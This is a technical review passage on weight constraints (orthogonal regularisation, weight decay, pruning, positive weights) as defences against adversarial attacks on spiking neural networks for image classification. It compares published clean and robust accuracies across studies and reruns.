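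Cisse and colleagues also had a computational reason for keeping the rows orthogonal. Limiting the length of each row takes little computation, but it does not control the spectral norm. For example, 64 identical rows of length 1 have a spectral norm of 8. Cisse and colleagues considered it impractical to compute the largest singular value during training unless the rows were orthogonal. Yoshida and Miyato weakened that argument in the same year by using power iteration to estimate this value quickly.

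### Choosing the strength

Ding and colleagues tested β from 0.001 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and found little effect on clean accuracy. They chose 0.001 for VGG-11 and 0.004 for WideResNet-16 because these values gave the highest accuracy under FGSM, and then used them for CIFAR-100 too. These results are weak evidence for a precise optimum because they come from a one-step attack and a shared random seed. Someone training a different network should repeat the search, preferably with an iterated attack.

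The timing of the constraint may also matter. In conventional networks, Bansal and colleagues found that orthogonality penalties helped early in training but could slightly reduce accuracy near the end. They lowered λ from 0.1–0.2 to 0.001 after 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and set it to zero after 120. Their goal was accuracy on clean inputs, but a defence depends on the singular values of the final weights, which would drift away from 1 if the constraint were switched off for the last part of training.

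### The gap in convolutional layers

The reshaped matrix describes what a convolution does to a single patch of its input. The full convolution applies the same matrix to overlapping patches, and one input value can appear in up to k² of them. The norm of the full convolution can therefore be larger than that of the reshaped matrix.

A 3 × 3 kernel with one input channel, one output channel and every weight equal to 1/3 shows the largest possible gap. Its reshaped matrix is a single row with norm 1, so the orthogonal correction does not change it. But if an attacker raises every input by 0.01, each output away from the border rises by 0.03. A kernel with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere has the same reshaped norm but does not amplify perturbations.

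Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, prove bounds which imply that the true spectral norm of a convolution with a k × k kernel lies between the norm of the reshaped kernel matrix and k times that norm. For 3 × 3 kernels, the two norms differ by at most a factor of 3 per layer, which compounds to 3⁸ = 6,561 over eight layers in the worst case. Their results also show that the maximum factor falls to 2 when a 3 × 3 convolution moves two pixels at a time, and that the reshaped norm is exact for 1 × 1 kernels.

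The gap is typically smaller. Grishina and colleagues measured a norm of 49.35 for a convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels and random Gaussian weights of variance 1. This is roughly 1.5 times the norm of the reshaped matrix, which is about √576 + √64 = 32.

Cisse and colleagues allowed for the overlap by dividing the output of each convolution by a constant, 3 for a 3 × 3 kernel. Ding and colleagues do not include this factor in the update they state. In a spiking network without normalisation, dividing by 3 would also cut each neuron's input to a third, and many neurons might no longer reach their threshold.

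Another option is to penalise the norm of the convolution itself. Grishina and colleagues' bound on this norm does not depend on image size, and using it as a penalty raised the training time of a conventional ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 141.0 to 143.6 seconds per epoch. Training with a related penalty on the largest departure from orthogonality took 171.8 seconds per epoch. Grishina and colleagues measured clean accuracy with these penalties but did not test robustness to attack.

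Brau and colleagues note that the orthogonality penalty is no longer guaranteed to converge when it is extended to full convolutions. According to *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), researchers working on conventional networks soon moved from regularisation to layers that are orthogonal by construction.

### Batch normalisation after the correction

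Batch normalisation changes the map again. Let hᵢ be the weighted input to output channel i. In the standard form, the layer subtracts the channel's mean μᵢ, divides by its standard deviation φᵢ, multiplies by a learned scale υᵢ and adds a learned shift bᵢ:

BN(hᵢ) = υᵢ(hᵢ − μᵢ)/φᵢ + bᵢ

After training, μᵢ and φᵢ are fixed. The shift and the mean cancel when one subtracts the perturbed run from the clean run, so the perturbation passes through an effective weight matrix

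W̃ = GW, where G is diagonal with entries υᵢ/φᵢ

Jia, Li and colleagues (2019) prove in *Orthogonal Deep Neural Networks* that if the stored matrix W has orthonormal rows, the singular values of the effective matrix W̃ are the absolute values of each output channel's learned scale divided by its standard deviation. For example, if a layer has two output channels with learned scales of 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, the singular values of W are both 1, while those of W̃ are 2 and 0.5.

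Sparse spikes can make the amplification larger. If each input fires independently with a probability of 10%, its variance is 0.09. A row of length 1 then produces an output with a standard deviation of 0.3, and normalisation with a learned scale of 1 multiplies the row by 3.3. At a firing probability of 50%, the factor is still 2. Correlated inputs or a different learned scale would change these numbers, but the orthogonal correction does not keep the factor at 1.

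Dividing by 3 for convolutions would have no effect if batch normalisation followed, since normalisation cancels any change in the length of a row. It preserves the angles between rows, however, and these affect the effective spectral norm. For example, 64 identical rows with a common ratio υ/φ have an effective spectral norm of 8 times that ratio, whereas for 64 orthonormal rows the norm equals the ratio.

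Grishina and colleagues found some practical benefit despite normalisation, because penalising the norms of the convolutions in their ResNet-18 also lowered the norm of each convolution combined with the batch normalisation after it. They used a different penalty and a conventional network, so their experiment does not show how large the effect is in a spiking network.

Jia and colleagues propose a version of batch normalisation that limits the spread of the ratios υᵢ/φᵢ. At each training step it computes their average α and keeps every ratio between α/(1 + ε̃) and α(1 + ε̃), with ε̃ = 0.2 in one of their experiments. This keeps the singular values close together but does not fix α, so the singular values could all still be near 3. Anyone who needs a particular spectral norm should measure it on W̃.

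Ding and colleagues warn that the batch normalisation in their networks may harm robustness, and they suggest training without its adverse effects as future work. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) supports this concern with a theoretical result that batch normalisation makes the Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth in deep networks with linear activations.

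### Measured effects inside the network

Ding and colleagues found that the singular values in WideResNet-16 clustered around 1, which confirms that the correction outweighed the classification loss at β = 0.004. These values describe only the stored weights and do not reflect the effects of overlapping patches or normalisation.

The smaller spike train distances are stronger evidence, because Ding and colleagues measured them after each of 13 layers with the convolutions and batch normalisation in place. Differences between the clean and perturbed runs grew less, whatever the effective norms were.

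However, the distances may also be smaller because the network fires less often and so has fewer spikes to lose or shift, even if each spike is just as easy to disturb. Comparing firing rates as well as distances would separate the two explanations.

### Training time

For a matrix with C rows, the correction needs about 2C multiplications per weight. A forward pass through a convolution uses each weight once for every output position, time step and image. The ratio of the two costs is therefore

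2C / (positions × time steps × batch size)

With eight time steps and batches of 64, the ratio is about 0.02% for a layer with 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 grid, while it is 50% for a layer with 512 channels on a 2 × 2 grid. The regularisation therefore adds computation mainly in the wide, late layers. The relative increase is smaller than in a conventional network, which makes one pass per image instead of eight.

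Jia and colleagues timed comparable methods on conventional networks with 20 layers:

| Method | Plain network, seconds per step | Residual network, seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| No orthogonality constraint | 0.0702 | 0.0754 |
| Orthogonality penalty | 0.0930 | 0.0844 |
| Exact orthogonality at every step | 0.2034 | 0.2042 |
| Limiting singular values once per epoch | 0.0718 | 0.0768 |

The exact method nearly tripled the training time but did not improve clean accuracy over the approximate methods. The last row shows the benefit of correcting the weights less often. Jia and colleagues decompose each matrix once per epoch and move any singular value outside a narrow band around 1 to the nearest edge of the band.

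Ding and colleagues suggest reducing the computation their correction requires by regularising only a sample of the weights or by regularising less often. Cisse and colleagues describe a version of sampling that corrects a random subset of rows. Correcting half the rows takes about a quarter of the multiplications, but each update then enforces orthogonality only between the selected rows. Regularising every fourth step with β = 0.004 gives nearly the same total correction as regularising every step with β = 0.001.

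### The attacks that complete SNN-RAT

For its adversarial training, SNN-RAT draws one of four attacks with equal probability before each training step and perturbs the whole batch. The attacks pair two ways of choosing the perturbation with two ways of computing the gradient:

| | Gradient through every time step | Gradient through average firing rates |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
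| FGSM with randomisation (RFGSM) | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |

Backpropagation through time follows the membrane potentials across time steps and uses a surrogate derivative at each spike. The rate-based method treats all time steps as equivalent and replaces the derivative between the firing rates of adjacent layers with a constant. It ignores spike timing but takes far less computation.

Ding and colleagues chose one-step attacks because iterated ones take several gradient computations per batch. They included RFGSM because earlier work had found it an effective substitute for PGD in adversarial training. Mixing the gradients exposes the network to perturbations that a single approximation might miss. The weight update always uses backpropagation through time, whichever attack perturbed the batch.

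In the paper's timing test, attacks with backpropagation through time took nearly three times as long as attacks with the rate-based gradient. If a rate-based attack takes 1 unit of time and one with backpropagation through time takes 3, an equal mixture averages 2 units per batch, a third less than using backpropagation through time for every attack. The ordinary training step takes additional time.

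The perturbation budget during training is 2/255, a quarter of the 8/255 that Ding and colleagues use in their main tests. The network is therefore tested on larger perturbations than it was trained on.

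## Using weight decay, sparsity and sign constraints instead

A designer can also lower a layer's gain by shrinking all its weights, removing some of them or restricting their signs. These constraints are easier to apply than the orthogonal correction, and many networks already use weight decay to limit overfitting or pruning to save memory. Researchers have tested them much less as defences.

### Weight decay

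Weight decay adds (κ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, where κ sets its strength. With a learning rate of η, each plain gradient step becomes

W → (1 − ηκ)W − η∇L

The factor 1 − ηκ shrinks every singular value in the same proportion. The spectral norm, the spiking Lipschitz constant and the sum of absolute weights into each neuron also shrink, so a perturbation moves the next layer's potentials less.

Weight decay controls the worst case only loosely, because its penalty depends on the sum of the squared singular values. A matrix with 64 singular values of 1 has the same penalty as a matrix with one singular value of 8 and 63 of zero, but one-eighth the spectral norm.

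Batch normalisation after the layer cancels any uniform shrinking of the weights. Without normalisation, shrinking can first make neurons more fragile and eventually silences them. The table shows the example neuron with a leak factor of 0.5, a threshold of 1 and a constant input of 1. The last column gives the drop in input that stops the neuron from firing within eight steps.

| Weight | First spike | Drop in input that silences the neuron |
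|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | step 3 | 0.163 |
| 0.55 | step 4 | 0.087 |
| 0.51 | step 6 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | never | already silent |

Reducing the weight from 0.6 to 0.51 lowers the gain by 15% but makes the neuron about ten times easier to silence. A perturbation budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, is then more than enough to silence it.

At its usual settings, weight decay may be too weak to have either effect. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues, 2025) uses a weight decay of 0.0001 throughout, with an initial learning rate of 0.001 when training the spiking network. In batches of 64, its 80 passes through CIFAR-10 would take 62,560 updates. Even if the learning rate never fell, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by only 0.6% over those updates. By comparison, the orthogonal correction at β = 0.001 halves a singular value's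 deviation from 1 in about 350 updates.

Studies of robustness in spiking networks mostly use weight decay as a default training setting. The exception is the ablation by Ding and colleagues, which includes networks trained with an L2 penalty. No study appears to vary the strength of weight decay in a spiking network and measure robust accuracy at each setting.

Even the effect of weight decay on clean performance has received little attention. *Improving Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks via Regularization and Normalization* (2022) notes that nobody had thoroughly investigated its benefits in spiking networks. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) compares five strengths from 0 to 0.1 on a control task. Performance fell as the strength increased, and even 0.001 reduced the success rate. Stronger decay also reduced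 spiking somewhat, which is consistent with neurons falling silent. The training data were continuously refreshed, so there was little overfitting for weight decay to prevent.

Results on image classification are more favourable. Zhang, Xu and Tao (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization of Spiking Neural Networks Through Temporal Regularization*, use an L2 penalty that weakens over the time steps of each run. Apart from a tiny constant, its value for a single weight w at step t is

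κw² / (1 + |w|(e^(δ(t−1)) − 1))

where δ is the rate of weakening. At δ = 0 this is ordinary weight decay, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 78.55%. At δ = 0.25 it was 79.51%, with a standard deviation of 0.34 points over three runs. The comparison has no arm without any penalty, so it does not isolate the benefit of weight decay itself.

The network uses the same weights at every time step, so the training loss contains only the average of this penalty over time. With four steps and δ = 0.25, the average is 95% of the ordinary penalty for a weight of 0.1 and 71% for a weight of 1. The method is in effect weight decay that is relatively weaker for large weights. This may help clean accuracy, but large weights contribute most to a layer's gain. Zhang and colleagues did not design the method as a defence.

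### Sparse connectivity

Pruning permanently sets some weights to zero. Removing a connection can only lower the sum of absolute weights into a neuron, so it reduces the worst-case effect of a per-pixel attack on the first layer. However, it can raise or lower the spectral norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of 1.41, but replacing the −1 with zero raises the norm to 1.62 because the rows are no longer at right angles.

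Pruning the smallest weights also lowers the gain by a smaller percentage than the share of connections removed. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the smallest 70% account for 22% of the sum of squares. Removing them from a large random matrix lowers the sum of absolute weights by 42% but the spectral norm by only about 12%.

The main evidence on pruning in spiking networks under attack comes from Schmolli and colleagues. They found adversarial training of very sparse spiking networks from scratch difficult, so they do most of the work in a conventional network:

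1. Train a dense conventional network for 100 epochs with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. The training attack is ten-step PGD with a budget of 2/255.
2. Choose which weights to keep, set the rest to zero and continue adversarial training for 30 epochs.
3. Copy the remaining weights into a spiking network of the same shape, with eight time steps and no leak. Set each layer's threshold to 0.3 times the 99.7th percentile of the weighted inputs to its neurons.
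4. Train the spiking network adversarially for another 80 epochs, adjusting the weights and thresholds while a fixed mask keeps the removed weights at zero.

They compare three ways of choosing the mask in step 2. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights in each layer. HYDRA learns an importance score for every weight by gradient descent on the adversarial loss, with the weights frozen, and keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer. HARP also learns how many weights to remove from each layer, so some layers can stay denser than others.

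The table gives clean and robust accuracy for VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10. The attack is ten-step PGD at 8/255, repeated with an ensemble of surrogate gradients.

| Weights removed | Magnitude: clean / robust | HYDRA: clean / robust | HARP: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 / 27.9 | 92.0 / 27.9 | 92.0 / 27.9 |
| 50% | 91.8 / 28.4 | 90.7 / 27.9 | 89.0 / 25.1 |
| 70% | 92.0 / 30.0 | 90.9 / 28.2 | not reported |
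| 90% | 88.7 / 26.1 | 89.5 / 26.1 | 89.6 / 23.7 |
| 95% | 78.7 / 23.0 | 86.9 / 23.7 | 88.1 / 23.9 |
| 99% | 44.9 / 9.2 | 69.1 / 15.3 | 85.2 / 22.9 |

Magnitude pruning and HYDRA leave robust accuracy roughly unchanged up to 70% sparsity. Beyond that, both lose accuracy on clean and perturbed images. HARP keeps far more accuracy at 99% sparsity, probably because it can prune small layers less. The first layer of VGG-16 has 1,728 weights and 64 output channels. Removing 99% of the weights from every layer would leave the first layer with 17, so at least 47 of its channels would receive no input from the image.

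The increase from 27.9% to 30.0% with magnitude pruning is the best sign that sparsity might add robustness. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is about 0.45 points for each figure, so the choice of images probably doesn't explain the gain. But the gain shrinks to 1.1 points at a budget of 4/255 and 0.4 at 2/255. The conventional network that supplied the weights was slightly less robust after pruning, at 24.5% against 25.2% for the dense version under ordinary PGD. Variation between training runs could account for a difference of this size.

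The gain also disappears on other data. Schmolli and colleagues tested a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and VGG-11 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images. On CIFAR-100 at a budget of 4/255, removing 70% of the weights by magnitude lowered robust accuracy from 23.3% to 21.6%, while HYDRA kept it at 23.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 69.6% to about 68% with either method. On TinyImageNet at 2/255, HYDRA had a robust accuracy of 25.9% at 70% sparsity, compared with 25.8% for the dense network. Clean accuracy fell from 58.0% to 56.9%. At 95% sparsity, robust accuracy was 19.6% and clean accuracy was 49.4%.

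Under a stronger attack, with 40 PGD steps instead of ten, the dense network and the HYDRA network at 70% sparsity also have almost the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (25.8% and 25.9%).

Another experiment separates the pattern of connections from the values of the weights. Schmolli and colleagues trained spiking networks with 90% sparsity from scratch, using the same adversarial objective as in step 4:

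| Connections | Initial weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Untrained | 87.4% | 11.9% |
| HYDRA mask | Untrained | 88.2% | 9.7% |
| HYDRA mask | From the robust conventional network | 89.5% | 26.1% |

The learned mask was better than a random one only when it was combined with the robust network's weights. The strength of the earlier adversarial training mattered even more. Raising its perturbation budget from 2/255 to 8/255 and increasing the weight of the TRADES penalty raised robust accuracy at 90% sparsity to 40.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 83.2%.

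Pruning therefore preserves, up to a point, the robustness that adversarial training creates. Every network in the study had adversarial training, so the results do not show what pruning alone would do to an undefended spiking network. Step 3 also makes a large effect unlikely, because if pruning reduced all the weighted inputs to a layer by 12%, the initial threshold would fall by 12% too, and the ratio of gain to threshold would stay the same.

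Recalibrated thresholds may also explain why the sparse networks kept firing. They fired more than the dense one, with about 317,000 spikes per image at 90% sparsity against 276,000. But each spike travels along fewer connections, and the estimated energy use was 6.1 times lower. The main reasons to prune are therefore to save memory and energy.

Combining pruning with an orthogonality constraint looks difficult. Schmolli and colleagues tried to adapt SNN-RAT and another regularised form of adversarial training to networks with 90% sparsity, but training became unstable and sensitive to its settings. The orthogonal correction also generally puts non-zero values back where the pruning mask has zeros. Reapplying the mask removes them but undoes part of the correction.

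### Positive weights and spike times

Sign constraints are most useful in networks with time-to-first-spike coding, where each neuron fires at most once. *Spike timing reshapes robustness against attacks in spiking neural networks* (2023) reports that coding by precise spike timing can itself improve robustness, so a fair test of a sign constraint would use the same coding with and without the constraint.

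Neuman, Dold and Petersen (2024), in *Stable Learning Using Spiking Neural Networks Equipped With Affine Encoders and Decoders*, analyse a simple neuron of this type. Each incoming spike makes the potential rise along a straight line whose slope is the synaptic weight, and the neuron fires when the potential reaches 1. If the weights are positive, the potential never falls, so the neuron always fires eventually. Leaving out transmission delays, the firing time is

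t_out = Σ wⱼtⱼ / Σ wⱼ + 1 / Σ wⱼ

where the sums run over the inputs that arrive before the neuron fires. The first term is a weighted average of the input times.

An average cannot move further than the values it averages, and this limit still holds for the output spike time when the set of contributing inputs changes. Delaying every input by h delays the output by exactly h. With positive weights, delaying only some inputs by h cannot delay the output by more than h or make it earlier. So if no input spike moves by more than h, no output spike does either, regardless of the number of layers or the size of the weights.

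A single negative weight can break this guarantee. Suppose input A has weight 1 and arrives at time 0, while input B has weight −1 and arrives at time 1. The potential reaches the threshold of 1 just as B arrives, and the neuron fires. If B arrives at 0.99 instead, the two slopes cancel, the potential stays at 0.99 and the neuron never fires. If a third input C with weight 1 then arrives at time 10, the neuron fires at 10.01 instead of 1, so moving B by 0.01 delays the output by about 9.

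This last version requires the weights to have a positive sum. In *Expressivity of Spiking Neural Networks*, Singh, Fono and Kutyniok (2023) use this condition to ensure that every neuron fires, and prove that such networks can still compute discontinuous functions. Only the stricter condition that every weight is positive rules out these discontinuities.

A network of positive weights alone is too limited for most tasks, because delaying an input can never make an output earlier. Neuman and colleagues therefore place an ordinary linear map, the encoder, before the spiking layers and another, the decoder, after them. Both may have negative weights. Their bound for the complete network is

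‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖∞ ≤ √(d₀ d_out) · ‖W_in‖F · ‖W_out‖F · ‖x − x̃‖∞

Here ‖ ‖∞ is the largest change in any entry, d₀ is the number of input values and d_out the number of output neurons. W_in and W_out are the matrices of the encoder and decoder, and ‖ ‖F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The formula does not include the synaptic weights.

The bound holds globally and has no additive term, unlike Theorem 1 of Ding and colleagues, but it is loose. For 784 pixels and ten output neurons, with an encoder and decoder that pass their values on unchanged, it gives a factor of 7,840, while the true factor is at most 1. If the perturbation budget is set per pixel, using each matrix's largest row sum of absolute weights gives a tighter bound.

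Suppose an encoder turns a pixel value x into a spike at time 1 − x. An attack with a budget of 8/255 moves each input spike, and therefore each output spike, by at most 0.031. If the absolute weights in every row of the decoder sum to 20, each class score changes by at most 0.63. No attack within the budget can then change the prediction if the predicted class leads every other class by more than 1.26.

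It is an open question how often a trained network would reach such a lead, because averaging also shrinks the timing differences in the clean signal. Suppose one neuron has weights 0.6 and 0.4, another has 0.4 and 0.6, and their shared inputs arrive at times 0 and 1. The neurons fire at 1.4 and 1.6, so a gap of 1 between the inputs becomes a gap of 0.2 between the outputs. The decoder has to multiply the output gap by 5 to restore the original, which amplifies any perturbation by the same factor.

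Neuman and colleagues report competitive clean accuracy with positive weights on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. These are easy tasks, and the experiments do not show how much the constraint would lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 or raise accuracy under attack.

Their theory also gives a reason not to shrink positive weights. If every weight is at least b in a network of depth L, changing each weight or delay by up to h moves an output spike by at most L(1 + 1/b²)h. Lowering b from 1 to 0.1 raises the factor for each layer from 2 to 101. The bound covers changes to the parameters rather than to the image, so it is more relevant to stable training than to attacks.

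### Weight sums and the causal-pieces bound

Dold and Petersen (2025), in *Causal pieces*, study a neuron with a more realistic response. Each input spike starts a synaptic current that decays exponentially, and the neuron adds up the current without leak. An input with weight w therefore raises the potential by w in total, quickly at first and then more slowly. If time is in units of the current's decay constant and each firing time t is written as z = eᵗ, the neuron fires at

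z_out = Σ wⱼzⱼ / (Σ wⱼ − θ)

The sums again run over the inputs that arrive before the neuron fires. The weights of these inputs must add up to more than the threshold θ for the potential to reach it.

Differentiating the firing time shows how much each input time matters:

∂t_out / ∂tₖ = wₖzₖ / Σ wⱼzⱼ

Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing on the right-hand side. With two inputs at z = 1, which is time 0, and a threshold of 1, the numbers are:

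| Weights | Excess over threshold | z_out | Firing time | Influence of each input | Largest weight ÷ excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 3 | 1.33 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.2 | 6 | 1.79 | 0.5 | 3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | none | never fires | none | none |

Shrinking both weights from 1 to 0.6 does not protect the firing time against small shifts in the inputs. Slightly delaying one input delays the output by half as much in both cases. The smaller weights do make the neuron more sensitive to weight changes. Raising one weight by 0.01 makes the spike 0.005 earlier at (1, 1) but 0.04 earlier at (0.6, 0.6).

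Shrinking the weights can also let more inputs affect the output. If a third input of the same weight arrives at z = 4, it has no effect when the weights are 1, because the neuron has already fired at z = 2. With weights of 0.6, the neuron fires at z = 4.5 and the third input has two-thirds of the total influence, so an attacker can exploit a pixel that previously had no effect.

The last column of the table is the bound that Dold and Petersen prove for the influence of a single input. Their full bound covers changes in the input times and the weights together, as long as the same inputs cause the output spike:

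|Δt_out| ≤ 2n · max(w_max/δ, τ/δ) · (largest change)

where n is the number of contributing inputs, w_max the largest absolute weight, δ the excess of the weight sum over the threshold and τ the decay constant of the current. They call a region of inputs and weights in which the same connections cause the output a causal piece. The bound holds only within one piece, and crossing into another can make the firing time jump.

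For positive weights the bound is loose, because the influences of the inputs are positive and add up to 1. It is more informative when the signs are mixed. Suppose an input with weight 2 arrives at z = 1 and another with weight −0.9 at z = 1.9. The excess is 0.1, and the neuron fires at z = 2.9. The influences still add up to 1, but they are 6.9 and −5.9, so delaying the positive input by 0.01 delays the output by about 0.07. The bound for each input is 20.

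Dold and Petersen conclude that a neuron is more stable when few inputs cause its spike and their weights exceed the threshold by a wide margin. If all the weights are positive and their sum exceeds the threshold at every neuron, the whole network is globally Lipschitz continuous. They suggest enforcing the condition on the sum with a regularisation term. A simple version, added to the loss for each neuron, is

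K · max(0, θ + m − Σ wⱼ)

where K sets the strength and m is the desired margin. With θ = 1 and m = 1, the weights (0.6, 0.6) fall short by 0.8, and the penalty pushes both of them up until they sum to 2. Weight decay would push them down towards silence.

Regularisation that raises weights is already used to train time-coded networks. Mostafa, whose 2017 work on temporal coding supplied the formula for z_out, penalised low weight sums to keep neurons firing. The penalty was meant to make training succeed, not to defend the network. Dold and Petersen call this kind of regularisation "weight-bumping".

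Raising the weights also has a limit. With weights of 2 and inputs at z = 1 and z = 3, the neuron fires at z = 2, before the second input arrives. With weights of 1, it would fire only after both inputs had arrived. A neuron that fires on its earliest inputs resists changes in the later ones because it does not use them, but the network may need that information to classify the image.

In Dold and Petersen's experiments, positive-weight networks with two hidden layers had nearly the same clean accuracy as conventional networks on MNIST, satellite images and a small synthetic task. Dold and Petersen did not attack these networks, so the case for positive weights and large weight sums as a defence still depends on the theory.

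## Measuring the gain in robustness and the cost in clean accuracy

Researchers have run more attack tests on the orthogonal correction than on any other weight constraint for spiking networks. Ding and colleagues isolated its effect by comparing four VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10, one pair with adversarial training and one pair without. In each pair, one network had the orthogonal correction and the other had an L2 penalty. Every attack had a budget of 8/255.

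| Adversarial training | Weight constraint | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | L2 | 93.06% | 12.78% | 0.04% |
| No | Orthogonal | 91.09% | 26.60% | 0.85% |
| Yes | L2 | 92.04% | 37.49% | 16.63% |
| Yes | Orthogonal | 90.74% | 45.23% | 21.16% |

Without adversarial training, the orthogonal correction doubles accuracy under FGSM but barely helps against PGD, where the network classifies 85 of the 10,000 test images correctly instead of 4. The correction also lowers clean accuracy by 1.97 points, or 197 images.

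Testing only at a budget of 8/255 may hide a benefit at smaller budgets. PGD already reduces the undefended networks' accuracy to nearly zero at 4/255, so a constraint that doubled the perturbation a network could withstand might still leave accuracy near zero at 8/255. Only tests at 1/255 or 2/255 would show the gain.

When added to adversarial training, the correction lowers clean accuracy by 1.30 points and raises accuracy under PGD by 4.53 points. Together, the two defences raise accuracy under PGD by 21.12 points, which is more than the 17.40-point sum of their separate gains (0.81 for the correction and 16.59 for adversarial training).

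Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the network faces an attack. If an attacker perturbs a fraction p of the inputs, overall accuracy is (1 − p) times clean accuracy plus p times robust accuracy. The correction therefore pays off when

p > clean loss / (clean loss + robust gain)

The break-even point is 22% of inputs with adversarial training and 71% without it. This calculation treats every error as equally harmful, which may be wrong where attackers try to cause the most damaging errors.

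### What the comparison leaves out

Because the other networks have an L2 penalty, none of the four shows how VGG-11 would perform without a weight constraint. Relative to an unconstrained network, the orthogonal correction would lower clean accuracy by 0.97 points if L2 itself raised it by one point, and by 2.97 points if L2 lowered it by one point.

An L2 penalty can be a strong constraint at common settings. In their later experiments, Ding, Pan and colleagues used an L2 strength of 0.0005 for the networks without the orthogonal correction. They trained for 100 epochs in batches of 64, with a learning rate that fell from 0.1 to zero. Over the 78,200 updates, the penalty alone would shrink the weights to about 14% of their initial size.

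The ablation used a single seed, so chance could also explain part of the differences between its results. If its runs vary as much as those of Zhang and colleagues, which had a standard deviation of 0.34 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.48 points. Drops in clean accuracy of 1.30 and 1.97 points would then be hard to attribute to the seed, though they could still depend on the training settings.

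### Full SNN-RAT on four pairs of network and dataset

SNN-RAT lowers clean accuracy on all four pairs that Ding and colleagues tested. It improves overall accuracy only when the share of attacked inputs exceeds the value in the last column.

| Network and data | Clean, undefended | Clean, SNN-RAT | Loss in points | PGD, undefended | PGD, SNN-RAT | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 93.06% | 90.74% | 2.32 | 0.04% | 21.16% | 10% |
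| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-10 | 94.38% | 92.69% | 1.69 | 0.00% | 22.71% | 7% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 73.33% | 70.89% | 2.44 | 0.02% | 10.38% | 19% |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | 75.33% | 69.32% | 6.01 | 0.00% | 11.31% | 35% |

These losses include the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training. Where the ablation separates that drop from the correction's, the split depends on which is added first. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, adding adversarial training to the undefended network lowers clean accuracy by 1.02 points, and then adding the correction lowers it by another 1.30. In the other order, the correction lowers it by 1.97 points and adversarial training by another 0.35. The correction therefore accounts for between 56% and 85% of the total 2.32-point loss.

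The other three pairs have no such intermediate networks. A stronger correction does not by itself explain the loss of 6.01 points. WideResNet-16 has four times the β of VGG-11, but it has the same β on CIFAR-10, where its loss is the smallest of the four.

In a rerun by Wang and colleagues, adversarial training accounted for 4.89 of the 5.87 points of clean accuracy lost, and the regulariser for the rest. Their undefended WideResNet-16 had a clean accuracy of 73.46% on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training lowered it to 68.57%, and adding the regulariser lowered it further to 67.59%.

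Ding and colleagues' finding that clean accuracy hardly changes for β between 0.001 and 0.005 also seems to suggest that the correction is cheap. However, even the weakest of these settings may already hold the singular values close to 1. Suppose the classification loss pushes a singular value up by 0.0002 at every update. The value settles where the correction, β(s³ − s), cancels the push:

| β | Resting singular value |
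|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 2.8 |
| 0.0001 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 1.09 |
| 0.005 | 1.02 |

Raising β from 0.001 to 0.005 would barely change the weights in this example, so it would barely change clean accuracy. Any loss of accuracy would occur as β rises from zero to 0.001, which is outside the published range.

Ding and colleagues also tested black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no knowledge of the network, and describe them as almost ineffective against SNN-RAT. On CIFAR-10, SNN-RAT raised VGG-11's accuracy under black-box PGD from 4.61% to 77.43%. That is still 13 points below the network's clean accuracy, and across the four pairs the drop ranges from 10 to 17 points.

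### Reruns of the regulariser and SNN-RAT

Later papers have retrained both defences as baselines for their own methods. *MPD-SGR*, from a different research group, reports averages over five runs of 300 epochs each. The table compares its VGG-11 results with the 2022 results, both at eight time steps. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, under FGSM attack and under PGD attack.

| Data and defence | 2022 | *MPD-SGR* |
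|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, orthogonal only | 91.09 / 26.60 / 0.85 | 92.49 / 25.18 / 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, SNN-RAT | 90.74 / 45.23 / 21.16 | 91.41 / 45.00 / 22.95 |
| CIFAR-100, orthogonal only | not reported | 72.82 / 10.14 / 0.27 |
| CIFAR-100, SNN-RAT | 70.89 / 25.86 / 10.38 | 69.43 / 19.07 / 9.23 |

The CIFAR-10 results under attack are close in the rerun and the 2022 paper, so the 2022 figures are unlikely to have come from a favourable random seed. On CIFAR-100, the FGSM result is almost seven points lower in the rerun. One possible reason is a difference in adversarial training. *MPD-SGR* describes a two-step PGD attack, while the 2022 mixture contains only one-step attacks.

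With the regulariser alone, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 1.40 points higher in the rerun than in the original. This difference between two versions of the same defence is about as large as the loss of clean accuracy measured for it in the ablation. *MPD-SGR* uses the regularised network as its baseline and has no L2 network for comparison, so it cannot measure that loss directly.

The choice of surrogate gradient matters more. *MPD-SGR* tried three other surrogate functions with the regulariser in place. Clean accuracy for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 ranged from 86.82% to 92.15%, and accuracy under PGD from 0.24% to 3.13%. If a study changed both the surrogate and the weight constraint, readers could easily mistake one effect for the other.

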